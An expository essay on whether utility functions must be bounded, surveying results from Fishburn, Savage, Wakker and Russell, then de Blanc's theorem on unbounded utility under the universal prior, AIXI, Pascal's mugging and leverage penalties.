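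Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers lotteries with finitely many outcomes. The expected utility of such a lottery is a finite sum, so an agent that values n years of life at n, with no upper limit, can satisfy all the axioms. The theorem does not determine how this agent should rank a St Petersburg lottery, which has infinitely many outcomes.

Suppose we apply the same axioms to every *countable* lottery, meaning one whose outcomes can be put in a finite or infinite list. Every lottery then has a real-valued utility, and the utility of a finite mixture is the weighted average of the utilities of its parts. But the utility of an infinite lottery need not equal its expected utility. *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (Fishburn, 1970) describes preferences that give each of the outcomes 1, 2, 3 and so on a utility equal to its number, but can give an infinite lottery over them a utility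 of 0. An agent with such preferences could rank the St Petersburg lottery below its smallest prize.

To exclude such cases, Fishburn adds a weak form of dominance, which is enough to make utility bounded. If every outcome of a lottery is better than some outcome y, the lottery must be at least as good as y, and if every outcome is worse than y, the lottery can't be better than y.

The proof is short. Choose an outcome y with utility 0, and suppose there is no upper limit to utility. Then some outcome x₁ has a utility of at least 2, some x₂ at least 4, some x₃ at least 8, and so on. Let L be the lottery

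L = 1/2 x₁ + 1/4 x₂ + 1/8 x₃ + ...

Each of the first n prizes contributes at least 1 to the utility of L, so together they contribute at least n. With the remaining probability, 1/2ⁿ, L yields one of the later prizes. These are all better than y, so by dominance this part of L is at least as good as y and contributes at least 0. The utility of L is therefore at least n for every n, but no real number is that large. A similar argument shows that utility must also have a lower limit.

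The proof assumes that the agent ranks L, that every lottery has a real-number utility, and that weak dominance holds. Few people would want to reject such a weak form of dominance, so most attempts to keep unbounded utility involve rejecting at least one of the other two assumptions.

### Savage's seventh postulate

Leonard Savage's theory, published in 1954, derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences between *acts*, which assign an outcome to every possible state of the world. The first six of his seven postulates imply that an agent ranks acts with finitely many outcomes by expected utility. The seventh extends this to all acts by requiring that if act A is at least as good as every outcome of act B, then A is at least as good as B, and if A is no better than any outcome of B, then A is no better than B.

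Savage did not foresee that his postulates imply bounded utility, according to Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (1993). Savage and Fishburn discovered this later, and Kenneth Arrow found the same for a similar set of axioms.

The proof in Fishburn's book again uses a St Petersburg gamble. Let f be an act that pays 2, 4, 8 and so on, depending on when a coin first lands heads. For any outcome, we can cap f's prizes high enough that even the capped act is better than that outcome, so f is better than every outcome. Let g be the same act, except that it pays 4 instead of 2 if the first flip is heads. Then g is also better than every outcome. By the seventh postulate, f is at least as good as g and g is at least as good as f, so they are equally good. But g pays more if the first flip is heads and the same otherwise, so by Savage's Sure Thing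 Principle g is better.

An agent might accept that f and g are equally good because both have infinite expected utility. An exercise in Fishburn, which he credits to correspondence with Savage, shows that such an agent can satisfy every postulate except the Sure Thing Principle. Suppose the agent can raise a prize from 1 to 2 if a coin lands heads. If tails pays a fixed amount, the agent prefers the higher prize. If tails pays a St Petersburg lottery, both options have infinite expected utility, so the agent is indifferent. Under the principle, the payment for tails shouldn't affect the choice, because it is the same in both options.

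### Ranking fewer gambles

Economists have mostly attributed the bound to Savage's sixth and seventh postulates. Wakker thinks the main problem is that Savage requires the agent to rank *all* acts. His axioms keep Savage's other postulates but require a complete ranking only of a limited set of acts, all with finite expected utility, so utility can be unbounded. The set can include acts with infinitely many outcomes, such as a normally distributed payoff, which can be arbitrarily large but has a finite average.

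Wakker's key condition, *truncation-continuity*, concerns what happens when we cap an act's prizes. If the act's expected utility is finite, a high enough cap reduces it by as little as we like. For example, a lottery that pays n with probability 1/2ⁿ has an expected utility of 2, and capping its prizes at 10 removes only about 0.002. The St Petersburg lottery has infinite expected utility, but a cap of 1,024 reduces it to 11, and any higher cap also leaves it finite. *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn 1975) also gives axioms that allow some lotteries with infinitely many outcomes without forcing utility to be bounded.

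The online essay *Utility need not be bounded* defends this approach by comparing it to measuring the area under a curve. Some curves, such as a sine wave that continues forever, have no total area, and mathematicians accept this without concluding that numbers must have an upper limit. The essay proposes revising Savage's axioms to admit the St Petersburg lottery as a special case but exclude worse-behaved gambles, such as a version in which every second prize is a loss.

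One commenter replied that people give some credence to such offers and have preferences about them. The commenter compared excluding these gambles to claiming to get around Arrow's theorem on voting by excluding the elections in which a voting system fails. The essay's author answered that the new axioms exclude less than Savage's, since they allow every ranking that Savage's allow and more. That is a fair defence of the axioms, but it doesn't help an agent that already faces one of the excluded gambles.

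Christiano raised a similar worry about allowing only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Suppose a child may face any of infinitely many decisions in later life, each with finitely many possible outcomes. The child never faces an infinite lottery, but its parents do, because how they raise the child affects what it would do in each of those decisions.

Allowing every lottery with finite expected utility doesn't solve this, because being uncertain which allowed lottery you face can amount to facing a forbidden one. Receiving a utility of 2, 4, 8 or any higher power of 2 for certain has a finite value. But an agent that will receive one of these amounts, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, faces a St Petersburg lottery, which has infinite expected utility.

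The restriction also limits what the agent may believe. Suppose it values every happy life equally and thinks that, for every N, the chance of more than N happy lives in the future is 1/N. The expected number of happy lives is then infinite. If the chance were 1/N² instead, the expected number would be finite. The agent should choose between these beliefs based on evidence, and its wish to keep its utility unbounded isn't evidence for the second.

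### Comparing infinite lotteries without giving them values

An agent can allow infinite lotteries and leave only some of them unranked. Wakker suggests adapting Weizsäcker's overtaking criterion, which compares differences instead of totals.

For lotteries with only good outcomes, one such rule compares two lotteries by capping their prizes at the same level and then raising the cap without limit. One lottery is better if its capped expected utility eventually stays higher than the other's by at least some fixed positive amount. The two are equally good if the difference shrinks to zero. When both expected utilities are finite, the rule gives the same result as comparing them directly.

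The rule also ranks some lotteries with infinite expected utility. With a cap of 1,024, a St Petersburg ticket is worth 11 and a 50% chance of getting one is worth 5.5. The difference keeps growing as the cap rises, so the full ticket is better. A ticket plus 1 unit is better than a ticket alone, because the difference approaches 1. Two separate tickets are equally good because they have the same probabilities.

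This ranking is transitive and satisfies independence, since mixing both lotteries with the same third one only multiplies the difference by a constant. It also respects stochastic dominance. But it leaves a pair unranked if the difference keeps changing sign, as overtaking does with streams. An agent that uses the rule also has a reason to pay not to learn what its ticket is worth, like Lin in Russell and Isaacs's example.

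*How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations* develops another approach based on differences, Mark Colyvan's relative expected utility theory. The theory compares two options by averaging how much better one turns out than the other in each state of the world. A ticket plus 1 unit is better than the same ticket by exactly 1, even though neither has a finite expected utility.

Goodsell's *Decision theory unbound* treats the puzzles about unbounded utility as a reason to reassess the most basic principles connecting probability and value. It uses the resulting theory to discuss expected utility and principles about symmetries of utility. Fishburn proved that any such theory with no upper limit on utility and a ranking of every countable lottery must either violate weak dominance or leave some lotteries without real-number utilities.

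### Infinite values instead of unlimited finite ones

Giving up real-number utilities isn't enough to allow unlimited finite stakes. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, shows this by dropping continuity but keeping *countable independence*, a strong principle about infinite mixtures. Under this principle, one mixture is at least as good as another if every part of it is at least as good as the matching part of the other, and it is better if some part with positive probability is also better. Countable independence is the counterpart for lotteries of the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which Lin violates.

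If continuity is assumed, a complete ranking of countable lotteries satisfies countable independence if and only if it orders them by the expected value of a bounded utility. Russell credits this result to David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick and to Peter Hammond. His own theorem is that, without continuity, a complete ranking satisfies countable independence if and only if it compares lotteries lexicographically by their expected utilities at a sequence of levels, using each level only to break ties at the more important ones. There may be infinitely many levels, but the utilities at each level lie between −1 and 1.

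For example, an agent might have two levels:

- The more important level has utility 1 for eternal life and 0 for any finite life.
- The less important level has a bounded utility for the length of a finite life.

This agent would rather have a one-in-a-billion chance of eternal life, and otherwise die at once, than live a million years for certain. That violates continuity, because the agent prefers any chance of eternal life, however small, to a long finite life. But it doesn't violate countable independence.

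St Petersburg preferences violate countable independence because they rank a lottery above each of its possible prizes. That axiom would then make the lottery better than itself, as in the previous section.

This also rules out an endless series of outcomes, each infinitely better than the last. A lottery with some chance of each outcome would be better than any of them, since for every outcome it offers some chance of an infinitely better one. An endless series in which each outcome is infinitely less important than the one before is still possible, as long as there is a most important level.

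Russell concludes that decision theory has two separate problems with infinity. One, shown by the St Petersburg lottery, comes from finite values with no upper limit. The other comes from infinite value, as in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any earthly loss. Countable independence protects an agent only from the first problem. An agent with the two levels above might rarely use the lower one, since almost any choice could slightly change its chance of eternal life.

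| Theory | Gambles the agent must rank | Main assumptions | Must utility be bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | lotteries with finitely many outcomes | independence, continuity | no |
| Fishburn | all countable lotteries | independence, continuity, weak dominance | yes |
| Savage | all acts | Sure Thing Principle, seventh postulate | yes |
| Wakker | some acts, all with finite expected utility | Savage's other postulates, truncation-continuity | no |
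| Russell | all countable lotteries | countable independence | yes, at each level |

### What a bound costs

Suppose an agent cares about how many happy years, N, it will live, and its utility is

1 − exp(−N/c),

where c is a fixed number of years. Utility starts at 0 and rises towards 1 without reaching it. At c years it is 0.632, and at 5c years it is 0.993. A 99% chance of anything whatever, with nothing otherwise, is worth at most 0.99. The agent therefore prefers 5c years for certain to a 99% chance of any lifespan, however long. It would even prefer 14c years for certain to a 99.9999% chance of any lifespan.

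This is timidity in the sense of Beckstead and Thomas. The table shows what the devil's trades in their example are worth to this agent if c is 100 years:

| Trades accepted | Years of life | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 0.631 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The agent stops after the third trade. It would turn down a fourth even if the prize were 10¹⁰⁰ years, because a 0.996 chance of any prize is worth at most 0.996. If c is a million years instead, the agent stops after seven trades.

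Even with bounded utility, the agent always prefers a longer happy life, because under this formula it has a higher utility. The agent therefore ranks guaranteed outcomes exactly as it would if its utility were N, and only its attitude to risk changes. An agent that maximises the expected number of years prefers a 1% chance of 1,000c years to a guaranteed 9c years, because the gamble has an expected value of 10c years. The bounded agent prefers the guaranteed 9c years.

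When stakes are small compared with c, the two agents behave almost identically. At one hundredth of c, utility is only 0.5% lower than a straight line would make it. An agent with a large enough c is therefore nearly neutral about risk in everyday choices, and its timidity appears only when the stakes approach c. The axioms don't determine c, though, so someone has to choose the scale at which the agent starts turning down good gambles. (Discounting makes a similar choice indirectly, because capped rewards and a fixed discount factor already give a bounded total.)

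The bound creates another problem if N is the number of lives saved instead of years lived. Suppose two distant regions each have c people in danger. Under the first plan, a coin flip decides which region is saved. Under the second, it decides whether both regions are saved or neither. Each person has a 50% chance of survival under both plans, so no individual has a reason to care which one the agent chooses. The expected number of survivors is also c under both. Yet the agent strongly prefers the first plan, because saving exactly one region is worth 0.632, while a 50% chance of saving both is worth only 0.432.

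*Utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* argues on similar grounds that bounded utility is rational but undermines utilitarianism. A bounded utility function can't satisfy impartiality together with either Separability or Goodsell's Anteriority. This is a serious problem for a planner who wants to treat everyone's welfare alike. But Goodsell and Russell showed that unbounded utility also conflicts with these principles if the agent respects stochastic dominance, so the planner can't keep them just by removing the bound.

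A more basic objection is that nobody should adopt a bound for mathematical convenience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, responded to McGee's Dutch book by saying that his utility function is "not up for grabs" and that he loves life without any upper limit. A bounded rescaling wouldn't satisfy him, because his preference concerns gambles on longer lives as well as certain outcomes. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* defends bounded utility with several appeals to intuition but concedes that none of them is a properly satisfying argument.

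Yudkowsky is right that a theorem can't determine what people should value. But the principles behind the bound also express preferences about gambles. Someone who wants to take every trade the devil offers may be just as sure that a lottery shouldn't be better than all its prizes, or that they shouldn't pay to avoid learning a lottery's result for free. The theorems show that these convictions conflict, so anyone who holds them all has to decide which to give up.

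## Can an agent that considers every computable hypothesis have unbounded utility?

An agent with unbounded utility can avoid the St Petersburg contradictions if it never faces a gamble with infinite expected utility. Whether it faces one depends partly on its beliefs. An agent that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express, and weights them by simplicity, faces such a gamble almost every time it tries something new.

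In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a way to assign a probability to every computable hypothesis. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts what the agent will observe. Before any evidence, a program ℓ bits long has a probability of about 2^−ℓ, so a 10-bit program gets about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one in a million. These starting probabilities are called the *universal prior*. Observations then eliminate the programs whose predictions fail.

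In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter used this prior to define an idealised agent called AIXI. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes AIXI as following the policy with the highest expected total reward across all computable environments, ignoring the computation needed to find that policy. No computer can run AIXI, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that some algorithms approximate it and improve with more computing time.

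### When new actions have no expected utility

Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, showed that such beliefs don't fit with unbounded utility. In his model, the agent chooses a whole number, which represents an action, and the environment returns another, which represents the result. The agent has tried finitely many actions and doesn't know what the others do. The theorem has three conditions:

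- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment that fits the results so far.
- Some program can calculate a positive floor for these probabilities. Given the code for any such environment, it outputs a positive number no larger than the environment's probability.
- The size of the agent's utility, ignoring its sign, is never below some computable function that has no upper limit.

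Under these conditions, no untried action has a finite expected utility, because the products of probability and utility don't add up to a finite total. Every unbounded computable utility function meets the third condition. An agent whose beliefs meet the first two conditions and whose utility function is computable therefore has finite expected utilities if and only if that function is bounded.

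The universal prior meets the second condition because a program's length in bits gives a computable lower bound on its probability. More data doesn't help, because however much the agent has observed, infinitely many programs fit all of it and predict different results for the next new action.

### Payoffs that outgrow their improbability

The problem is that a short program can specify an enormous number. Suppose one hypothesis predicts that the next action will have a payoff of 2, another predicts 2² = 4, another 2⁴ = 16, and so on, with each payoff equal to 2 raised to the power of the previous one. Suppose also that the program for the nth hypothesis is 100 + n bits long.

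| n | Payoff | Prior probability | Contribution to expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2⁻¹⁰¹ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| 2 | 4 | 2⁻¹⁰² | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| 3 | 16 | 2⁻¹⁰³ | 2⁻⁹⁹ |
| 4 | 65,536 | 2⁻¹⁰⁴ | 2⁻⁸⁸ |
| 5 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 2⁻¹⁰⁵ | 2⁶⁵⁴³¹ |

The first four hypotheses together contribute less than 10⁻²⁶, but the fifth contributes a number with 19,697 digits. If each program were a million bits longer, the fifth hypothesis would contribute a negligible amount, but the sixth would contribute far more than the fifth does now.

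An agent could make this particular series converge by lowering the probabilities faster. De Blanc's proof shows that this can't work in general if the probabilities have a computable floor. Suppose we list all programs and let B(n) be the largest output of any of the first n programs on a given input, ignoring those that never stop. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If it didn't, some computable function F would be greater than B everywhere. We could then write a program that computes its own position p on the list and outputs F(p). B(p) would have to be at least F(p), which contradicts F being greater than B everywhere.

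Each program that stops can be turned into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis reproduces all the known results and, for any new action, runs the program and returns a result whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the program's output. The floor on the hypothesis's probability is computable, so 1 divided by that floor is too, and the programs' outputs exceed it infinitely often. Infinitely many terms in the expected utility series are therefore at least 1 in absolute value, so the series can't converge.

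Comparing two actions by the difference in their utilities doesn't help, because the differences don't converge either. The same method produces hypotheses in which one untried action has an enormous payoff and another has almost none, and hypotheses in which the payoffs are reversed.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the theorem to an agent that acts repeatedly and values its whole sequence of perceptions. No single perception has to be valuable. Suppose each day is good or bad, and utility is the number of good days before the first bad one, with any finite utility assigned to a life with no bad days. A short program can generate 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ good days followed by a bad one, so expected utility is infinite under every policy.

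De Blanc thinks his most questionable assumption may be that utility depends only on perceptions, which would mean that people care about seeing their families but not about the families themselves. But dropping this assumption may not help, since a short program can also describe a universe with 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ people.

He also suggests using an uncomputable utility function, such as the length of the shortest program that generates the agent's perceptions. This utility is unbounded, but its expected value is finite if the ith program on a list has a probability of 2⁻ⁱ. Its expected value is infinite under the universal prior, which gives long programs more combined weight. In any case, few people would want an agent to value complexity for its own sake.

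### A supposed counterexample

A dispute on an online forum helps clarify what the theorem covers. One reader set utility equal to the environment's result and considered a list of environments in which the ith never returns more than 2ⁱ. The ith environment had probability 3/4ⁱ, so it contributed at most 3/2ⁱ to expected utility. Expected utility was therefore at most 3, even though utility was unbounded.

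The arithmetic is correct, but this agent has excluded most computable environments without any evidence against them. Other readers replied that a counterexample can use any data, prior and utility function that meet the conditions, but the hypotheses must include *every* computable environment that fits the data. One of them described a missing environment that matches the fourth on every action tried so far and returns −k for any other action k. The data can't distinguish these two environments, so an agent that considers one has to consider the other. The first reader conceded.

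The theorem applies to every finite set of data, every untried action, and every prior and utility function that meet the conditions. It therefore shows more than that each unbounded utility function fails for *some* set of possible environments, which that reader had also wondered about.

But this result doesn't apply to some priors that give every computable environment a positive probability. Suppose we list the environments that fit the data, and also list the possible actions. We give the ith environment a weight of 2⁻ⁱ divided by 1 plus the largest absolute utility it predicts for any of the first i actions, then scale the weights to add up to 1. For any given action, all but finitely many environments contribute at most a fixed multiple of 2⁻ⁱ, so every action has a finite expected utility.

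By de Blanc's theorem, this prior can't have a computable floor. Calculating the weights requires knowing which programs always return a result, which no algorithm can determine in general. One participant thought the second condition made the theorem easy to overstate. But a prior based only on program length automatically meets that condition, so an agent needs some other reason to use a prior that doesn't meet it.

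### Penalising high stakes

The best-known proposal of this kind is a response to *Pascal's mugging*, a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in 2007. A stranger asks for five dollars and promises in return to use powers from outside our universe to save an enormous number of lives. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky considers a promise to save a googolplex lives. A googol is 10¹⁰⁰, and a googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol. An agent that judges hypotheses by simplicity could dismiss a promise to save a googol lives if the stranger's story takes more than 332 bits to specify, because 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. It could dismiss a promise to save a googolplex lives for the same reason only if the story took more than a googol bits.

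A *leverage penalty* divides the probability of a hypothesis by the number of people the agent could affect if it were true. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for this. If a universe contains N people, only a few of them can be in a unique position to decide what happens to everyone else, so a randomly chosen person has roughly a 1/N chance of being in that position.

The agent also needs to penalise complexity. Otherwise it might have a 1/N chance of saving N lives for every N, and each of these possibilities would add one expected life, making the total infinite. With both penalties, the number of lives cancels out and only the complexity penalty remains. If the payoffs in the table were lives, the fifth hypothesis would contribute 2⁻¹⁰⁵ instead of 2⁶⁵⁴³¹.

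The main objection is that the penalty makes an agent ignore strong evidence. Suppose a physicist finds simple equations that fit all the astronomical data and imply that our descendants could number a googolplex. The agent must reject the equations because they imply that people alive today could affect all those descendants. It would need around a googol bits of evidence to change its mind, whereas Yudkowsky estimates that human eyes supply about a million bits per second.

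The penalty is less of a problem at smaller scales. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and puts the prior probability of being among the humans who decide its future at around 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome that prior.

The agent may act on a claim it doesn't believe. Suppose the stranger tears open the sky, which is a billion times more likely if the promise is true than if it is false. The probability that the stranger can save N lives rises from 1/N to a billion divided by N, so paying saves a billion lives in expectation. The agent hands over the five dollars, even though it remains almost certain that the promise is false.

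Yudkowsky found this unsatisfactory and suggested that an agent should reconsider its prior when it sees such evidence. But the agent can account for that change in advance. If it gives the torn sky a probability of 10⁻¹², and would give the promise a probability of 1/1,000 after seeing the sky tear, it should already give the promise a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵.

Another objection, from *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, is that the penalty gives no reason to expect a finite population. Suppose the agent is choosing a policy for all its copies. There may be N copies, one of which meets an honest mugger who will kill the rest unless it pays. Paying then saves about N lives, and this doesn't depend on any particular copy being the one with the influence. It is more likely that there are N copies and every mugger is lying, which makes refusing look better. But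 there may also be N² copies and N honest muggers, each with power over N lives, which makes paying look better again. The answer keeps changing as the agent considers larger populations, like the running total of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ....

Some people still prefer extreme scepticism to the alternatives. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* calls it the most promising way to justify refusing a mugger, but accepts that penalising large utilities in the prior doesn't prevent every long-shot gamble.

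A more general difficulty is that the penalty has to match what the agent values. Hanson's argument for the penalty concerns how many people an agent can affect. An agent that values the amount of gold in the universe without limit would need to penalise hypotheses on which it could create a lot of gold, and Hanson's argument doesn't support that. If the penalty did depend on an agent's values, two agents with the same evidence could disagree about physics only because they want different things.

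### Limits on total reward

AIXI doesn't need a leverage penalty if its total reward is limited. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) discusses the standard case, in which there are finitely many possible rewards and the weights on successive rewards have a finite sum. If total reward can't exceed 1, all the hypotheses in the table and their successors together contribute at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to expected total reward. The agent can consider every computable environment, but like any agent with bounded utility, it will turn down some gambles with enormous prizes.

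Wyeth and Hutter replace total reward with a utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and observations. Some of the programs the agent considers stop making predictions, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. We can treat the missing probability as the agent's chance of death or as ignorance about what it will observe next. In the second case, the agent can assume the worst possible continuation.

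Whether the missing probability means death or ignorance can change what the agent does. In one example, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes action 2, there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The weights on successive rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes that the lowest possible reward, 1, will follow forever. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

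Neither interpretation allows unbounded utility in Wyeth and Hutter's framework. They require utility to be continuous, which means that changes to a history affect its utility as little as we like if they come late enough. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. They also assume finitely many possible actions and observations, which together with continuity implies that utility is bounded.

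To see why, suppose utility had no upper limit. There are finitely many possible first steps, so for at least one of them, utility would have no upper limit among the histories that begin with it. The same would be true for some second step after it, then some third step, and so on. These steps form an infinite history. Utility would have no upper limit among the histories that share its first n steps, however large n is, which contradicts continuity.

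### What the theorem means for practical systems

De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply to ordinary machine learning systems. A system with a fixed number of parameters, each stored with finite precision, can represent only finitely many hypotheses. A reward stored as a standard 32-bit floating-point number can't exceed about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the system's expected utilities are always finite. The theorem therefore doesn't show that such a system must have incoherent preferences or that its designer must choose a particular limit on rewards.

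But a few unlikely hypotheses can still dominate a finite sum. With 32-bit rewards, a hypothesis with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ can contribute 340 million to expected utility, which is more than a guaranteed reward of 300 million. An agent that considers only the first four hypotheses in the table can safely ignore the unlikely ones, but adding the fifth changes its expected utility enormously. *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* makes a similar point about Pascal's mugging, where the answer from a finite set of outcomes can depend heavily on which outcomes are included. A designer who expands the range of hypotheses or rewards can therefore change a system's choices without giving it any new evidence.
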